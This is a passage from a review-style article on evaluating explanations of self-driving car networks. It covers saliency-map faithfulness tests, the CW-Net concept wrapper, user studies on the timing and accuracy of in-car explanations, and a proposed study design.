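The same caution applies to the attention maps of Cultrera and colleagues, which identified failed trips better than camera images did (average precision of 56.2% against 38.0%). The researchers scored each trip by its most unusual frame, which may show the collision itself, so the result doesn't establish that the maps would have given a warning in time. ThirdEye, a baseline in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), also derives a suspicion score from attention maps.

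Cultrera and colleagues compared built-in attention with three post-hoc methods, but they judged the maps by eye, so their comparison doesn't test faithfulness either. A fair comparison would compute all four maps for the network with attention and run the same deletion test on each.

In the most direct recent comparison, Yang and colleagues ran deletion and insertion on 1,000 nuScenes samples for three planners and computed a score from the distance between the new and original paths. The comparison included EAGLE, a slow search that adds one image region at a time, and their own method, which searches large regions first and then the parts of each.

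| Planner | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Minutes per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.424 | 0.652 | 5 |
| | EAGLE | 0.151 | 0.813 | 21 |
| | Coarse-to-fine search | 0.210 | 0.769 | 4 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.340 | 0.735 | 26 |
| | EAGLE | 0.153 | 0.876 | 106 |
| | Coarse-to-fine search | 0.154 | 0.776 | 21 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.252 | 0.594 | 3 |
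| | EAGLE | 0.082 | 0.836 | 11 |
| | Coarse-to-fine search | 0.109 | 0.778 | 3 |

They describe their method as beating RISE by a wide margin. That is fair for deletion, but for insertion the uncertainty ranges overlap on all three planners. A more basic problem is that both searches choose regions by measuring how far the path moves when a region is kept or removed. The test scores almost exactly the same thing, which gives the searches an advantage over RISE. The table is therefore good evidence that they find regions that move the path when kept or removed, but weaker evidence that their maps are more faithful in any other sense. The table also has no row for a random order or an edge filter.

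Collisions provide a more independent check, because neither method optimises for them. Statistics of the coarse-to-fine maps ranked a plan with a collision above one without about 77% of the time. With RISE maps, the figure was between 64% and 73%, depending on the planner. So the maps with better deletion scores also predicted collisions better. In unfamiliar scenes, flagging the riskiest 10% of plans caught 40% to 42% of those with the largest errors, about four times as many as random flagging would.

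*SPHINX* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which researchers masked the hottest regions of the heatmap in 13 frames of a steering sequence and reran the driving policy. They take the results as strong evidence that the explanations capture the causes of the behaviour. But the frames are neighbours and so similar that they are closer to a single example, which is too little to support that claim.

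No published study seems to have applied all five steps to the same set of saliency methods on a single driving network. Doing so would be more useful than publishing more example heat maps, and it wouldn't take much compute for a small network if only a few methods went through the retraining step.

### What nobody can measure well yet

There is no agreed score for explaining a path. Shanklin and colleagues limit their analysis to outputs where a higher value means more support for the decision, and note that other continuous outputs first require a choice of which changes count. Using the distance between paths avoids that choice by counting every change, but then moving the path half a metre sideways within a wide lane counts the same as moving the stopping point half a metre forward into the car ahead. A useful experiment would rank the same explanation methods on one planner by several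 scores, such as path distance, stopping distance, and how much higher the planner rates the stopping path than the best path that drives on. The tester would then render new simulated scenes without the traffic light or the car, and check which ranking best predicts what the planner does there.

Deletion tests also measure one output at a time, while a car acts on thousands. Small changes to each plan can add up, as they did when Nguyen and colleagues inserted a false car into a model's reasoning. An error can also disappear, as when a four-degree steering error in one frame is corrected in the next frames. To measure these effects, one could start many simulated runs from the same moment and, for a few seconds, mask either the regions marked on the map or equally large regions elsewhere. The distance between the cars at the end would show how much the marked regions matter for driving.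 A slow explanation method would make the test take longer but would not prevent it, because the simulator can pause while the method computes each map.

Many causes of a network's driving decisions lie outside the latest image. A planner may slow down because a gap has been closing over four frames, or because the car was already slowing. A fair test would rank every frame, every motion reading and the route instruction in a single list, then delete inputs in that order. A good test scene is one where a pedestrian steps behind a parked van just before the last frame. If removing the pedestrian from the earlier frames makes the car drive on, a faithful explanation must identify those frames as a cause.

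Most scores become unreliable when several causes are each sufficient. If a network brakes for either the light or the car, the deletion curve stays flat until both are gone, and a map that marks only one of them gets no credit. A better test could use four small networks, trained in a simulator to imitate experts with known rules: stop for the light only, for the car only, for either, or only for both. The tester would first check that each network had learned its rule by showing it the scene with both the light and the car, with only one of them, and with neither. Someone else would then see only the explanations and try to match each one to its network. RISE would fail to distinguish the "either" network from the "both" network, because its normalised maps for the two are identical. A list of the combinations that make each network stop would pass easily, which suggests that a single heat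 map is the wrong format for this problem.

Finally, nobody has a true explanation of a real planner against which to check a method's explanation. The best substitutes are systems in which part of the truth is known. In Sauer and colleagues' system, for example, the hand-written rules show which displayed value caused the braking, so anyone can check whether a method identifies that value. Researchers can also compare two independent interventions, as Gagvani and colleagues did with edited images and amplified features, but where those two disagreed, nobody can yet tell which was wrong.

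Researchers don't yet know whether results from such simple systems carry over to large planners. To find out, they could rank explanation methods by how often they recover the known rule in a small system, then rank them again by how well they predict a large planner's responses to new edits. If the two rankings match, tests on small systems would be enough to choose a method; otherwise, every planner would need its own evaluation.

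## Testing whether an explanation helps people

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to the person receiving it. A list of the 384 feature activations in Gagvani and colleagues' planner describes what the planner computed, but no passenger could use it to predict whether the car will stop. An explanation such as "stopping for the red light" is easy to use and persuasive, even when it is false. Anyone who claims that an explanation helps people therefore has to define "helps" and then test the explanation on people.

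### Four outcomes worth measuring

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the car | Pause a video before the car acts, ask what it will do and count the correct answers | The explanation gives the answer away, or the car does the same thing in nearly every scene |
| Taking over at the right moment | Let the car fail in a simulator and record whether and when the driver takes control | Someone who takes over constantly catches every failure |
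| Finding a fault | Plant a known fault and record who names it and how long they need | People also name faults that don't exist |
| Trust that matches reliability | Ask how likely the car is to handle each scene and compare the answers with how often it does | Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average |

A fair score for takeovers is $H - F$, where $H$ is the share of failures in which the driver takes control and $F$ is the share of safe scenes in which the driver takes control needlessly. A driver with $H = 0.9$ and $F = 0.6$ scores 0.3, while one with $H = 0.8$ and $F = 0.1$ scores 0.7. The second driver misses slightly more failures but is much better at telling failures from safe driving. Reaction times matter too, because a correct takeover can come too late.

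Measuring trust requires a similar comparison. Suppose a car handles 95% of dry scenes and 65% of wet ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. Someone who gives the car an 80% chance of success in every scene is right on average but trusts it too much in wet scenes and too little in dry ones.

Most studies only ask people how much they trust the car. This is a poor measure because a good explanation of a bad car should lower trust. Reported trust can also rise without people learning why the car acts as it does. *What and When to Explain?* (2023) describes a test in real vehicles with mixed-reality displays. Showing passengers what the car perceived improved their ratings of trust, safety and situational awareness, even without explaining the causes. Such a display could have the same effect even if the planner never used the information shown.

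### Named concepts on a real car

The most ambitious test so far showed explanations to a driver on the road. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) and installed it on a self-driving car. *Nature* published their study, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, in September 2026.

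The wrapper ties a machine-learning planner's decisions to concepts a person can name, such as "approaching pedestrians". The driver gets these concepts and their probabilities while the car is moving. In the main version, the concepts contribute to the planner's decision, so Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. They also compared driving quality and report that the wrapper didn't reduce performance. This matters for the human results because a wrapper that changed how the car drove would also have changed what people had to predict.

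The team describes three cases on the road in which the explanations improved the driver's understanding of the car. Without them, a driver whose car stops for no apparent reason must guess why and may expect the wrong behaviour next time. These cases show that a driver can use such explanations in a moving car, but three cases are too few to show how often they help.

Kenny and colleagues report that the explanations helped the driver predict what the car would do. This is more informative than a rise in reported trust, because anyone can compare a prediction with what the car then does. The researchers knew of no earlier work showing that such explanations could be both understandable and useful in a realistic deployment.

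The planner takes a symbolic description of the scene as input, not camera images, so the results may not carry over to a cloned network such as PilotNet. One of the road cases, which involved parked cars, used a parallel version of the wrapper whose concepts did not control the car. Those concepts may still have helped the driver, but the claim of causal faithfulness doesn't apply to them.

According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026), the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. An engineer reviewing a recorded drive has that time, but a driver who has to take over within two seconds may not. The newsletter also notes errors in the concept classification, so a label may be wrong even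 when the planner uses it. A driver who reads a mistaken "approaching pedestrians" label would then learn what the planner had concluded but be misinformed about what was on the road.

### When to explain, and how much

Experiments on when to give an explanation have mostly measured people's attitudes. In *Explanations and Expectations*, Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018) compared four conditions in a driving simulator: no explanation, an explanation seven seconds before the car acted, one within a second afterwards, and one beforehand with a request for permission. Their preliminary report covers only eight people. Trust averaged 5.9 out of 7 in the seven-second condition and 5.6 in the other three, and none of the differences was significant.

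Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, then ran the same four conditions with 32 people. Trust was again highest when the explanation came first, and this time the effect was statistically significant. The condition accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust ratings that remained after allowing for differences between people (calculated from the published test statistics). Anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly between conditions. When the team averaged the "before" and "after" conditions, trust was no higher than with no explanation.

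This is decent evidence that an explanation has to come early to raise trust, but each condition used different events, which could account for some of the difference. In the "before" condition, for example, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle, while in the "after" condition it changed lanes around a truck that had stopped abruptly. The car also never made a mistake and nobody took control, so the study can't show whether the additional trust was deserved or whether seven seconds' notice would help anyone prevent a crash.

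In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) measured driving as well as attitudes. Sixty-four students steered a simulated car that braked by itself when it detected a hazard. A quarter heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), a quarter heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a quarter heard both, and the rest heard neither.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. But drivers who heard both reported more negative feelings, and those who heard only the reason felt best, so a manufacturer that chose its messages by asking drivers what they liked would have rejected the safest one.

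Koo and colleagues attribute the bad feelings to overload, because the driver has to process two pieces of information at once. This is plausible, but they didn't measure mental workload. The safety result is also uncertain. Only one of the six safety measures, leaving the road, showed a significant effect. With six independent measures, at least one would reach the 1% level by chance about 6% of the time. The drivers were also still steering, so the result may not apply to a passenger with nothing to do.

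For the braking scene, these studies suggest giving a short message with a reason before the car slows. None of them tested whether the reason has to be true.

### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) varied the car's explanations but kept its driving the same. They showed 232 people short videos from the CARLA simulator, in which the car always drove correctly and lawfully. Each person watched nine scenarios in three versions. In the first version, the car gave a true explanation, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". In the second, it gave a false reason, for example by calling the pedestrian a cyclist. In the third, it also misdescribed its own action, for example by saying it was merging when it was slowing down.

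| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Correct explanation | False reason | False reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The share of answers in which people preferred relying on the car to taking control fell from about 37% to 24% and then to 16%. A false reason alone lowered confidence in the driving by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, estimated from the published standard errors, even though the driving was identical.

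Kaufman and colleagues found this surprising, but the participants may have been reasoning well. If the system that drives the car also writes the explanation, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence of poor perception, and the next mistake could affect the driving; if a separate captioner wrote it, the error may be unrelated to the driving. Passengers can't tell which system wrote the explanation, so they can't know how much an error should worry them. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because each participant in the study could compare correct and incorrect versions of the same scene.

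Every error in this study was visible through the windshield, but the false reason in the braking scene would not be. If the explanation is "stopping for the red light" while the network is responding only to the stopped car, people will still see a red light and feel their own car stop, so their ratings would probably stay high. Kaufman and colleagues mention earlier research in which people without expertise tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system.

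Vague wording can hide errors too. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. In one ride the explanations used vague terms, such as "traffic sign" for a red light and "road user" for a pedestrian. The other two rides had specific explanations, with errors in one of 22 explanations in one ride and 12 of 24 in the other. The errors, such as calling a car a van, never affected the driving.

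| Average | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Presses of a "confused, anxious or unsafe" button | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety was significantly higher in the ride with many visible errors than in either of the other two. The paper's summary also says that vague explanations led to lower feelings of safety, but the results don't support this. The vague ride scored almost the same as the specific one with few errors, and it didn't differ significantly from either specific ride.

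So a company could make passengers of an error-prone car feel better by making its explanations less informative. This might be reasonable if the passengers can't intervene and the car's errors are harmless, but it would deprive a safety driver of the warning that something is wrong. The same questionnaire score would count as a success in both cases, which is the main reason not to rely on it.

### Whether engineers find faults faster

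Engineers seem likely to benefit most from explanations, since they can run experiments to test what an explanation suggests. The evidence from the driving networks discussed so far consists of individual cases. An NVIDIA heat map marked a poor cue in a turn that the network steered badly. Jacob and colleagues' edited images showed that a classifier would move forward at a green light with a car in the way. Motzkus and Bernhard improved a planner's score by suppressing features. Somebody learned something useful in each case, but none of the three compares engineers with and without the explanation.

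Kenny and colleagues' evidence on finding faults is also anecdotal. In MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), Kenny says that real-time information lets people test the system during deployment. This is a sensible use, because a driver who notices a suspicious concept can report the moment to an engineer, who can rerun the scene with that object removed. The road cases don't show whether this finds more faults than reviewing every unexpected stop.

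Ordinary error analysis is a strong alternative to heat maps. Without using them, Codevilla and colleagues found the inertia problem by counting stalled runs, and Li, Yu and colleagues found VAD's reliance on the car's measured speed by changing the model's inputs. Heat maps can also waste an engineer's time. Most of the bright regions in Kim and Canny's unfiltered maps had no effect on the steering, so investigating each one would mostly produce false leads.

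I suspect explanations help most when the cause of a fault, such as a green reflection on a building, has no obvious label to search for, and least when a team can already sort its failures by speed, weather or type of road.

### A study that a team could run

A useful study needs a fault that participants can't detect from the driving alone. Researchers can create one by training two networks in a simulator. The sound network brakes for either a red light or a stopped car, while the faulty one brakes only when both are present, so it runs red lights on an empty road. The two behave identically in a scene with both a red light and a stopped car.

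The team then assigns people at random to three groups:

| Group | What they get | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Video of the car only | How much people learn from watching |
| Placebo | An explanation of the same length and style that contains nothing about this network's decision | How much comes from being given any explanation |
| Real explanation | The method under test | What the content adds to the placebo |

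A placebo matters because earlier research, as Omeiza and colleagues note, found that empty explanations can have similar positive effects to real ones. A good placebo for a stated reason is a sentence taken from another clip with the same action, and for a heat map it is the output of an edge filter.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Show each person 20 scenes from one of the two networks, with the explanation for their group. All of these scenes contain both causes of braking or neither.
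2. Show new scenes with only a red light or only a stopped car, pause before the car acts, and ask for a prediction. Leave out the explanation here, because "braking for the light" would give the answer away.
3. Let the person supervise the car in a simulator, with the explanation switched back on. Mix failures with safe scenes, and record $H$, $F$ and the reaction times.
4. Include some scenes where the car drives correctly but the explanation is wrong, and some where the car fails but the explanation sounds fine. These show whether people follow the explanation or the road.
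5. Ask what is wrong with the car, if anything, and how likely it is to handle each of several new scenes. Ask about general trust last, and report it separately.

Before collecting data, the team should commit to the share of correct predictions in the second step as the main outcome. Someone who assumes that both networks stop for either cause will be right about the sound network and wrong about the faulty one, so an explanation should be judged by whether it improves predictions about the faulty network.

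An 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups requires about $16/d^2$ people in each group. For a difference of 0.5, that is 64 per group, or 192 across the three groups. A team shouldn't assume the difference will be much larger, especially since comparing an explanation with a placebo will usually show a smaller difference than comparing it with no explanation.

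Few companies can spare 192 engineers for a debugging study, so each engineer can work on two networks with different planted faults, one with the explanation and one with only the usual logs, replays and the ability to change inputs. Half the engineers should start with the explanation, and the team should vary which fault comes with it. The team should time each engineer until their repair works on new scenes, because a convincing diagnosis can still be wrong.
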